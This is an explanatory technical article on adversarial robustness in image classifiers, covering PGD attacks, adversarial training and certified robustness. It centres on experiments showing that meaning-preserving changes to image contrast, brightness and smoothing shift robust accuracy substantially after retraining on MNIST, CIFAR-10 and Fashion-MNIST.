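# How Meaning-Preserving Changes to Images Affect Adversarially Trained Models

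## What does it mean for a model to be robust, and for a change to preserve meaning?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when somebody deliberately alters a picture's pixels. It works to some extent against very small alterations, but how well it works also depends on features of the pictures that have little to do with what they show. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the contrast and brightness of standard pictures so that a person would still name the objects correctly, then trained new classifiers on the altered pictures. Resistance to attack rose or fell a great deal, while the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers hardly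 changed over most of the range.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

Most of this research uses three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. An image file typically records each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so the classifier receives a CIFAR-10 picture as 3,072 numbers.

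An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but the network now classified it as a gibbon (described in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2017).

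Their explanation assumes that some score inside the model is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by ε × m × n. Even if ε is tiny, this change can be large because n is in the thousands even for a CIFAR-10 picture. Random noise of the same size doesn't do the same damage because it raises some terms and lowers others, and these changes largely cancel out.

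A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the picture, but each by at most 8 steps out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. A change that stays within the usual ℓ∞ budget can exceed the usual ℓ2 budget. For example, moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

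The limit, written ε, is called the perturbation budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. On MNIST, researchers commonly allow 0.3, nearly a third of the whole pixel scale, because the digits are almost entirely black and white and remain legible under a lot of grey.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes the changes that an evaluator assumes an attacker can make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a threat model should also cover the attacker's goals and knowledge. In most of the work on images, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who has full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack). Carlini and his colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but defend it because a model that fails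 against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. However, a model that withstands bounded changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### PGD, and training against it

Finding the most damaging change within a budget is a search problem. Goodfellow and colleagues solved it crudely, with a single step. For each pixel they computed whether raising its value would raise the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is), then moved the pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on CIFAR-10 like this:

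1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the harmful direction for each value.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to the edge of the budget. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, seven times in all during training and 20 times in their hardest test.

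Follow one pixel value through it. The original is 120 out of 255, so the attack may use anything from 112 to 128. Say that the random start is 117 and that the harmful direction is upward throughout. The value climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step reaches 129, one too many, and the projection returns it to 128, where the seventh step leaves it. In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

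Here x is the original picture, xᵗ the picture after t steps, y the true label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss, α the step size and 𝒮 the set of allowed changes. Π stands for the return to that set. For an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

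Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The trainer chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average worst-case loss over labelled pictures drawn from the distribution 𝒟. The worst-case loss for a picture is the largest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change δ, so the attacker's problem is the inner maximum and the trainer's is the outer minimum. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the trainer then updates the network on the attacked pictures, with their correct labels, as though they were ordinary data.

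Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the approach depends on PGD finding a nearly optimal solution. To check this, Mądry and his co-authors restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches will not do much better, though the experiment cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that no run found.

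The two symbols in the formula that matter for altered images are 𝒟, the distribution the images come from, and 𝒮, the set of changes the model has to withstand. Mądry and his co-authors intended 𝒮 to capture which images look alike to a person. They used a small ℓ∞ ball around each image and suggested richer notions of similarity as a direction for future work.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and certificates

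Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each image within a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues reported 98.8% clean and 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, at the far smaller budget of 8/255, they got 87.3% and 45.8%. Models have since improved, and the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, for that same budget reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the 98 models' clean accuracy is still 7.6 percentage points lower than that of an undefended network of the same or a closely related design.

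Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one because a better attack can only lower it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST model on their one-step examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group later found that networks trained this way at large budgets have almost no robustness against PGD, because the training had fitted them to a narrow family of attacks. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, a standardised set of four attacks, which reduces the risk of overestimating robustness but doesn't remove it.

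A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a given image cannot change within a stated set of perturbations, whatever attack is used. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering perturbations up to a stated size. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts certified methods and adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but notes that both tend to reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

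The proof concerns only the model's output. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that radius so that people would read them differently, for example turning a 3 into a 5. People changed their label for 88% of these images, and the model agreed with the human labels on only 12% of them. The proof was still valid, because the model's prediction stayed constant as certified even though the correct label had changed.

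So pixel distance is not a reliable measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and his co-authors examined small changes that alter what a picture shows, but large changes that alter nothing a person would care about are far more common in practice.

### Changes that keep the meaning

Statisticians describe a labelled dataset as draws from a joint distribution of pictures x and labels y, which factors into P(x) and P(y|x). P(x) describes how often each picture appears, and P(y|x) describes which label goes with a given picture. A semantic-preserving shift changes P(x) but keeps P(y|x) nearly fixed. For example, if a photographer's frog pictures are darker this year than last, the pixel values differ but the correct label is still "frog".

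The word "nearly" matters in that definition. Ding and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pictures again, but kept the old labels on the assumption that the content had survived. At their most extreme setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training fell from 95.0% to 80.3%, which they attributed to lost information. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on human raters, offers a stricter criterion: the label that people most often give must be the same before and after the change. A picture can still meet this criterion if the share of people who call it a cat falls from 95% to 55% after recolouring. A change can also preserve meaning and be noticeable, as when a photograph is brightened. Fazlija and colleagues treat whether people notice the change as a separate condition.

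The shifts that researchers study most fall into two groups. Some change pixel values where they stand:

- A gamma change replaces each value x, on the 0-to-1 scale, by x^γ. Photographers use it to correct exposure. A γ below 1 brightens the picture and a γ above 1 darkens it; Ding's group used values from 0.6 to 1.4.
- Saturation, as Ding's group use the word, pushes every value away from the middle and towards 0 or 1, until at the limit no intermediate values remain. It is closer to extreme contrast than to the "saturation" slider of a photo editor, which makes colours more vivid.
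- Smoothing mixes each value with those of its neighbours, so that the hard edge of a pen stroke becomes a grey slope.
- A hue shift turns all the colours round the colour wheel by the same angle. A red car becomes a green car. For objects that people partly recognise by colour the label is less safe, since an orange recoloured yellow may pass for a lemon.

Rotation and translation, by contrast, move the content of an image without changing its colours. Rotation turns the content about a point, and translation slides it sideways or up and down. These changes also preserve meaning only within limits, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Even small ones can be very large in pixel distance. If a picture has a black pixel next to a white one, sliding it by one pixel in that direction can change a value from one end of the scale to the other, which gives the change an ℓ∞ size of 255/255.

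### One pixel under a gamma change

Applying γ = 0.6 to a mid-grey pixel with value 0.50 changes its value to 0.50^0.6, or about 0.66. A viewer would describe this change as "a bit brighter", but the difference of 0.16, or about 41/255, is about five times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The largest change, about 47/255, happens to pixel values near 0.28 rather than to mid-grey. Pure black and pure white do not change, and only pixels close to one or the other stay within 8/255. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image would change by about 8.9 in ℓ2 distance, against a budget of 0.5.

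A gamma change fits within the budget for every image only if γ is between roughly 0.92 and 1.08, a difference in exposure that few people would notice.

The brightened picture therefore lies far outside the region covered by adversarial training, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is no evidence of whether the model will classify it correctly. Many classifiers do handle brighter pictures, and many were trained on images with some variation in lighting.

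### Retraining, testing a finished model, and attacking with the shift

Experiments on altered images come in three settings, and the min-max formula is a convenient way of keeping them apart.

In a retraining test, researchers replace the distribution 𝒟 by altering the training and test pictures in the same way, then train a new model with the same perturbation budget. Ding and colleagues ran this experiment, and they stress that it differs from moving a fixed model to new data. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gave 43.2% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and 79.4% on strongly saturated copies.

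In a fixed-model test, the parameters θ stay the same and only the test pictures change, as when someone installs a trained model and later replaces the camera. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies a demanding version of this test to ordinarily trained classifiers, using a shear, which slants a picture as italics slant type. For each of 100 correctly classified images, a verification program tried to prove that the answer would stay the same under every shear up to a given size. It succeeded for 76 images at size 0.1 and four at size 0.2. The other 96 images at size 0.2 were not necessarily all failures, because the program had a limit of 20 minutes per image. Researchers can also add a small pixel attack to a fixed-model test. They then measure the attack's budget from the altered picture, so a change such as brightening does not count toward it.

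When the shift serves as the attack, 𝒮 changes. For each image, the attacker picks the recolouring or movement that makes the model err. Fazlija and colleagues describe attacks that recolour only the parts of a photograph that would look natural in many colours, such as a background wall, and leave the sky and people's skin unchanged. Similar attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST recounts a study in which researchers went through 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients.

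A result in one of these settings does not establish what happens in the others. High robust accuracy after retraining on saturated pictures shows that a robust model for such pictures exists and that the training can produce it. A model trained on ordinary pictures might still fail on saturated ones, even though retraining would fix the problem.

A model can score much higher on a test that applies the same change to every picture than against an attacker who chooses a change for each one. Suppose that a model classifies 100 pictures correctly and that there are ten possible hue shifts, each of which fools it on a different ten pictures. Applying any one shift to the whole set gives 90% accuracy, but an attacker who chooses the shift for each picture can bring accuracy to zero. If the model instead withstood every shift on 60% of the pictures, its accuracy under any single shift would be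 at least 60%. An attack can establish this only if it tries all the shifts.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI models and systems for the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Carlini and colleagues argue that if developers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, defeating their model with another kind of change does not break the defence, because the developers never claimed to withstand it. Such an attack is still useful research, and it may show that the defence has little value in practice.

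## How much does robustness change when a model is retrained on altered images?

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from experiments that Ding and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. They wanted to explain why adversarial training worked so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The best ordinarily trained classifiers of the time had accuracies on the two datasets within three percentage points of each other. But the adversarially trained models from Mądry's group had almost twice as much robust accuracy on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST attacker could change each pixel by almost ten times as much.

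MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs differ in many ways, including their pixel values. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels spread over the whole range. To test whether this difference alone affects robustness, Ding et al. gave the digits more intermediate greys and pushed each colour channel of the photographs towards pure black and white, without changing what the images show.

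### How they altered the pictures

They smoothed the digits by sliding a square window of side s over each picture and replacing the value at each point with the mean of the values under the window. They then kept the higher of the blurred and original values at each pixel.

With a window of side 3, a black pixel touching the straight edge of a broad white stroke rises to 0.33, because three of the nine values under the window are white. A white pixel just inside the stroke would drop to 0.67 in the blurred copy, but it keeps its original value of 1 because that is higher. The stroke keeps its full brightness and gains a grey fringe, which widens as the window grows. The windows ranged from 2 to 8 pixels, in pictures 28 pixels wide. Another version, binarised MNIST, rounds every pixel to 0 or 1.

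They altered the photographs by saturation, which changes each pixel value x as follows:

$$\hat{x}^{(p)}=\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The quantity 2x − 1 is the pixel's distance from mid-grey, on a scale from −1 to 1. The exponent increases that distance when the saturation level p is above 2 and reduces it when p is below 2. Level 2 leaves the original dataset unchanged. A value of 0.60, slightly lighter than mid-grey, becomes 0.52 at level 1, 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. At level ∞ every value is 0 or 1, and since the formula acts on red, green and blue separately, only eight colours remain.

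Ding and colleagues trained two networks on each version of the data, one with ordinary training and one with PGD adversarial training, then tested both on that same version. On MNIST they used LeNet5, a small network with two convolutional layers (which scan the image with small filters) and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. On CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network with 28 layers and four times the basic width.

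The test attack used 40 steps of size 0.01 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 10 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A manual search for better training settings in the first experiments found none, and nearly all later experiments used the same settings.

### Digits with grey edges, photographs without greys

These are the results on MNIST, in per cent:

| Version of MNIST | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
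|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| Smoothed, window 2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 93.0 |
| Smoothed, window 4 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 90.3 |
| Smoothed, window 6 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 87.6 |
| Smoothed, window 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

The grey fringe makes almost no difference to ordinary training. Under adversarial training, robust accuracy drops from 98.1% on the binarised digits to 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones. Clean accuracy falls by only one point over the same range, so the extra errors come from the attack and not from digits that have become hard to read.

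The changes are larger on CIFAR-10. The last column below shows the share of images on which the attack failed to change the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Answer unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
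| 2 (original) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 82.9 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 98.4 |
| 64 | 89.6 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 99.1 |
| ∞ | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 99.2 |

Between the original images and level 16, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy rises by 36 points, while its clean accuracy falls from 85.4% to 79.9%. With ordinary training, clean accuracy falls by only two points. At level 16, the adversarially trained network's clean and robust accuracy are only half a point apart, so nearly all the errors it makes under attack are ones it also makes without the attack.

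Level 1 makes the pictures greyer and has the opposite effect. The adversarially trained network loses ten points of robust accuracy and eight points of clean accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network loses only 1.2 points of clean accuracy.

The highest levels don't belong in the comparison. Without human relabelling, clean accuracy under ordinary training is the only evidence that the images kept their content, and beyond level 16 it suggests that they didn't. It is down 5.4 points by level 64 and nearly 15 points at level ∞. Leaving these levels out has little effect on the argument, because robust accuracy has stopped rising by then.

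### Brightness, and clothes reduced to outlines

Differences in exposure are far more common in photographs than saturation at level 16. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with gamma values of 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 alongside the original. They report that clean accuracy hardly changed under ordinary training, while both clean and robust accuracy varied a great deal under adversarial training. This is the most realistic of their shifts, but they reported it in the least detail, with a chart and no table of values.

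Their other practical example uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Researchers often use it when they want a dataset harder than handwritten digits. Ding and colleagues made a second version with an edge detector, which keeps the outlines of each garment and discards the shading, and trained models on both versions as they had on MNIST.

With ordinary training, clean accuracy was lower on the outlines (88.3%) than on the full pictures (92.7%). With adversarial training, the outlines had both higher clean accuracy (87.2% against 81.2%) and higher robust accuracy (86.6% against 65.3%).

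Removing the shading raises the ordinary network's error rate from 7.3% to 11.7%, so this isn't a clean case of a meaning-preserving change. It does show that a dataset's difficulty for ordinary training is a poor guide to how hard it is to be robust on. Ding and his co-authors conclude that a new benchmark should be "harder in the right way".

### A proof for black-and-white digits

All the robust accuracies so far depend on the attack used to measure them, but for binarised MNIST there is also a provable bound. Ding and colleagues trained a small network with a method by Wong and Kolter, which uses linear programming to bound the worst effect of any allowed change and trains the network to keep that bound low. At ε = 0.3, the network had 97.65% clean accuracy and a provable robust error of 3.00%. That error includes every test image that the network gets wrong or for which the proof fails,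 so no attack within the budget can push robust accuracy below 97.00%.

On ordinary MNIST, where the strokes have a few grey pixels at their edges, the same method left a provable robust error of 37.70%, twelve times the error without those pixels. This difference probably overstates their effect, because provable error includes safe images for which the proof fails, and the 2018 method evidently failed on many of them. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports certified accuracy of up to 94.00% on ordinary MNIST at the same budget, an error of 6.00%.

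Most of the original gap of almost 35 points therefore came from the method, or from its trouble with grey pixels. Three points remain, and even that gap is between different networks with different kinds of training. The 3.00% figure is sound, and newer methods might well improve on it.

### Larger networks and stronger attacks

Ding and colleagues repeated the main experiments with networks of other sizes. On CIFAR-10, moving from the original pictures to level 16 raised robust accuracy from 35.0% to 65.0% in the narrowest network and from 45.5% to 75.5% in the middle one. On MNIST they tried six widths, from an eighth of the standard size to four times it. At every width, robust accuracy was higher with the binarised digits than with the originals, and higher with the originals than with the most smoothed digits.

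Between those extremes, the order is less consistent. For instance, the smallest MNIST network scored 71.7% with digits smoothed using a window of 8, but only 59.3% with a window of 6. The tables give one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so I would not read much into differences of two or three points.

The larger CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted badly. On the original pictures, the widest network had 90.3% robust accuracy on its training images but 43.2% on the test images, slightly worse than the middle-sized network. At level 16, it had 99.9% and 79.4%. Some of the advantage of saturated pictures may therefore be that this training recipe overfits them less. Adversarial training is sensitive to the details of the recipe. For example, a slightly different weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters, can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10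 by more than seven points. That is much less than the 36-point difference between the two test results, but enough to make the smaller differences in the table uncertain.

The attack is a more serious worry, because ten steps of PGD is a weak test by current standards. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested many kinds of published defences. In all but one case, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and the drop was larger than 10% in 13 of 49 cases.

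On MNIST, a stronger attack cannot close the gap between binarised and smoothed digits. The certified network for binarised digits keeps at least 97.0% accuracy under any attack, while the network for the most smoothed digits keeps at most 83.1%, since a better attack could only lower that figure. A more robust network for smoothed digits may exist, however. The 95.1% for the original digits is probably a little high. Mądry's group measured 89.3% under their strongest attack, and *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, gives 93.83% for a PGD-trained network of a different design.

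CIFAR-10 has no such certificate, and robust accuracy almost equal to clean accuracy can be a sign that the attack is failing. But a short calculation shows that the two can be equal at level 8. CIFAR-10 stores its values as whole numbers, and at this level even the two values closest to mid-grey, 127 and 128, end up about 32 steps from the middle. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps cannot push any value across the middle. A classifier that first rounded every value to 0 or 1 would therefore undo every attack within the budget and score 80.3%, the accuracy that ordinary training reached at level ∞.

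So robust accuracy of about 80% against any attack is possible from level 8 upwards. This makes the networks' scores of 78% to 80% in the experiment plausible, but it doesn't prove that those networks would be as accurate against every attack.

Robust accuracy on the original pictures has risen since 2019. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% on ordinary CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within a few points of the 2019 network's score at saturation level 16. Modern training therefore achieves most of the gain that saturation produced in 2019. It might also raise the score on saturated pictures, which has room to improve because ordinary networks reach 92.9% on them. If it did, robustness would still be sensitive to saturation, but with higher scores overall. If it did not, much of the sensitivity was a weakness of the older training.

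No one appears to have run that experiment or repeated the original ones with AutoAttack. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, discusses the 2019 results without mentioning a replication. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, call the sensitivity a critical finding, but they test 36 existing models on visibly altered images and don't retrain any on shifted data.

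Pan and Zufelt (2020) came closest to a replication in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, retraining networks on several datasets at half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed between 97.97% and 98.44%. Under attacks of only 2/255, the half-contrast network was seven or eight percentage points less accurate than the others, and under a single-step attack of 16/255 the gap reached 33 points.

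On CIFAR-10, robustness also mostly rose with contrast, though at 16/255 it was sometimes lower with double-contrast images than with the originals. On ImageNet, every undefended network fell below 5% accuracy under attack, which was too low to compare contrast levels. Pan and Zufelt used no adversarial training, and results from undefended networks don't reliably predict those from defended ones. Still, their finding that stronger contrast usually helps when the pixel budget is fixed is consistent with the saturation results.

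They also found that resizing the images can change robustness scores, though not always in the same direction. Without a defence, models trained on MNIST digits shrunk to half their width and height were more robust than those trained on the originals in nearly every test, while on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, models trained on the original size were the most robust.

### Comparing defences tested on different datasets

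With the same defence, network design and budget, Ding and colleagues obtained 43.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (level 2) and 64.0% on a higher-contrast version of it (level 4). If two laboratories each tested their own defence on one of these datasets, one defence could therefore look much better only because its images had higher contrast.

Competing methods often differ by far less than the effect of altering the images. On ordinary MNIST at ε = 0.3, *CTBENCH* compares a published certified accuracy of 93.10% for a basic method with 93.62% for a more recent one. After careful tuning, the basic method reached 93.8% and the best one 93.95%. In the 2019 experiments, the lightest smoothing, with a window of two pixels, lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points. That figure comes from single runs and measures accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, but it suggests that the effect of changing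 the images could easily be larger than the difference between methods.

One possible remedy is to adjust the scores. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, propose averaging a model's accuracy over a range of attack sizes and dividing by its accuracy at the start of the range:

$$R=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_{a}^{b}\frac{A(s)}{A(a)}\,ds$$

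Here A(s) is accuracy under an attack of size s, and attack sizes range from a to b. If a is zero, A(a) is clean accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attack does not reduce the model's accuracy. The division stops a model from looking robust merely because its dataset is easy. However, scores are comparable only between datasets with similar chance accuracy, so comparing a two-class dataset with a ten-class one would be misleading.

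The effect of saturation remains after dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy. In the 2019 results, which give robust accuracy at only one budget, the adversarially trained network keeps 51% of its clean accuracy under attack on the original CIFAR-10 images and 99% at saturation level 16. This gap is wider than the gap in raw robust accuracy because clean accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose.

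Robustness depends on the task as well as the images. Kunhardt and colleagues blended MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The two groups differed in robustness even though their images had the same statistics. The experiment included 20 training runs for each of three network designs, more than usual, but it used no adversarial training and tested only a single-step attack. Two datasets can therefore give different robustness scores because of how the images look, what the model has to recognise in them, or both.

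The choice of dataset can also decide whether one defence looks better than another. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several certified training methods with the same automated procedure. One of them, interval bound propagation (IBP), trains a network by tracking the range of values that each unit could take under attack. Another, MTL-IBP, combines that with adversarial training. These are the highest certified accuracies that they list for the two, in per cent:

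| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00 | 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.35 | 35.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 64.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 21.60 | 30.67 |

The methods look equal in the first two rows, but MTL-IBP is about nine points ahead in the last two. The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same images, so the difference between them comes from the budget alone. Kaulen and his co-authors suspect that this family of methods has reached its limit on MNIST, and they advise caution about any further advances reported there.

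These benchmarks cannot show that a change in appearance alone would alter the ranking of two defences, because they also differ in task and budget. The 2019 experiments cannot show this either, because they used PGD adversarial training throughout. Testing it would require retraining several defences on the same set of altered datasets, with the budget and attack held fixed. Ding and colleagues left open the related question of how to choose benchmark settings that match the robustness a system needs in practice, when another camera may expose its pictures differently.

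## Why can robustness change when the task stays the same?

Saturating the CIFAR-10 photographs raised robust accuracy by 36 points after retraining, while clean accuracy under ordinary training hardly changed. Ding and colleagues start their explanation with the best possible classifier, even if nobody can train it. Suppose T is a reversible change to pictures, so no two different pictures become the same one, and h\* is the best classifier for the originals. The classifier h\*∘T⁻¹ undoes T and then applies h\*, so it makes exactly as many mistakes on the altered pictures as h\* makes on the originals. The lowest possible clean error, called the Bayes error, therefore stays the same.

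Robust error, however, can change, because the attacker's limit is a distance measured on the altered picture, and T changes distances. Two pictures that differ by 20 steps in some pixel might differ by 5 or 60 steps after the change, but the attacker's limit is still 8 steps.

The argument about clean error applies only to the best possible classifier. It doesn't guarantee that a trained network will do equally well on both versions, so the stability of ordinary networks was an experimental finding. The argument also fails for changes that destroy information, such as rounding every value to 0 or 1, which can make different photographs identical.

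### A label that depends on one pixel, or on all of them

Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial dataset. Each pixel is an independent random value between 0 and 1, so the images look like static. In one version, the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above ½. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all d pixels is above d/2. A reversible map turns one version into the other, and a perfect classifier exists for both.

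Give these pictures the size of CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the one-pixel version, an attack works only if the first pixel lies within 8/255 of the threshold on either side. That is true of 2ε of the pictures, or about 6%. In the sum version, the attacker can move every pixel by 8/255 in the same direction, which shifts the sum by about 96. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is then at least

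$$1-\frac{1}{4d\epsilon^{2}}\approx 0.92$$

The bound is loose. Its proof takes the variance of each pixel to be 1/4, but a uniformly random pixel has a variance of 1/12, and with that value the same argument gives 97%. That figure is still too low. The sum of 3,072 such pixels has a standard deviation of 16, so the attacker can shift it by six standard deviations. By the normal approximation, all but a few pictures in a billion are vulnerable.

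The map between the two versions has to spread the information in one pixel over 3,072 pixels, so it is very different from brightening a photograph. The example proves that robust error can change while the Bayes error stays the same, but it doesn't show that a mild recolouring will have this effect.

It also measures the robust error of the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which is not necessarily the most robust one. In the sum version, a classifier that always answers "1" is wrong half the time, and no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%. The classifier with perfect clean accuracy has a robust error of almost 100%.

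### Converting the budget back to the original picture

For changes that act on each pixel separately, such as gamma and saturation, a little calculus shows what happens to the attacker's budget. Near a pixel value x, the change T stretches small differences by a factor of |T′(x)|, the slope of T at that point. An attacker who can move the altered pixel by ε can therefore do what would have taken a change of roughly

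$$\frac{\epsilon}{|T'(x)|}$$

to the original pixel. For gamma, T(x) = x^γ and the slope is γx^(γ−1). A budget of 8/255 on the altered picture then corresponds to these budgets on the original, in steps out of 255:

| Original pixel value | γ = 0.6 (brighter) | γ = 1.4 (darker) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.8 | 6.0 |

Brightening an image makes attacks weaker in its dark regions and stronger in its bright regions, and darkening does the opposite. Whether overall robustness rises or falls would then depend on which regions contain the detail that distinguishes the classes.

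These figures come from a calculation, not a published finding. They are exact only for the best possible classifier. For that classifier, retraining on altered pictures is equivalent to keeping the original pictures and giving the attacker a different budget for each pixel. A real network may also learn more easily from one version than the other.

The same reasoning applies to saturation, but the slope formula doesn't work at mid-grey, so the exact reach there must be calculated from the saturation formula. At level 1, which makes the photographs greyer, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a change of about 32/255 in an original mid-grey pixel. At level 4, it corresponds to a change of about 0.5/255. This fits the retraining results, in which robust accuracy fell at level 1 and rose at level 4.

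At level 16, most pixels are *more* exposed to attack than in the original photographs. For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.60 becomes 0.91, where a budget of 8/255 is equivalent to about 12 steps downwards or 21 upwards on the original scale. Yet robust accuracy at this level was close to its highest. As at level 8, no attack can push a pixel across mid-grey, so the pattern of light and dark survives. The average size of the converted budget therefore matters less than whether the budget is large enough to erase the information that the label depends on.

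### Why pictures of static would be hopeless

A result from geometry, called concentration of measure, suggests that robustness should be impossible however the budget converts. In a cube with many dimensions, any region that fills at least half the cube comes very close to almost every point outside it. Ding and colleagues apply this result to uniformly random pictures divided into ten equally common classes, wherever the boundaries between classes lie. If a classifier has perfect clean accuracy on these pictures, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can defeat it on at least 94% of them.

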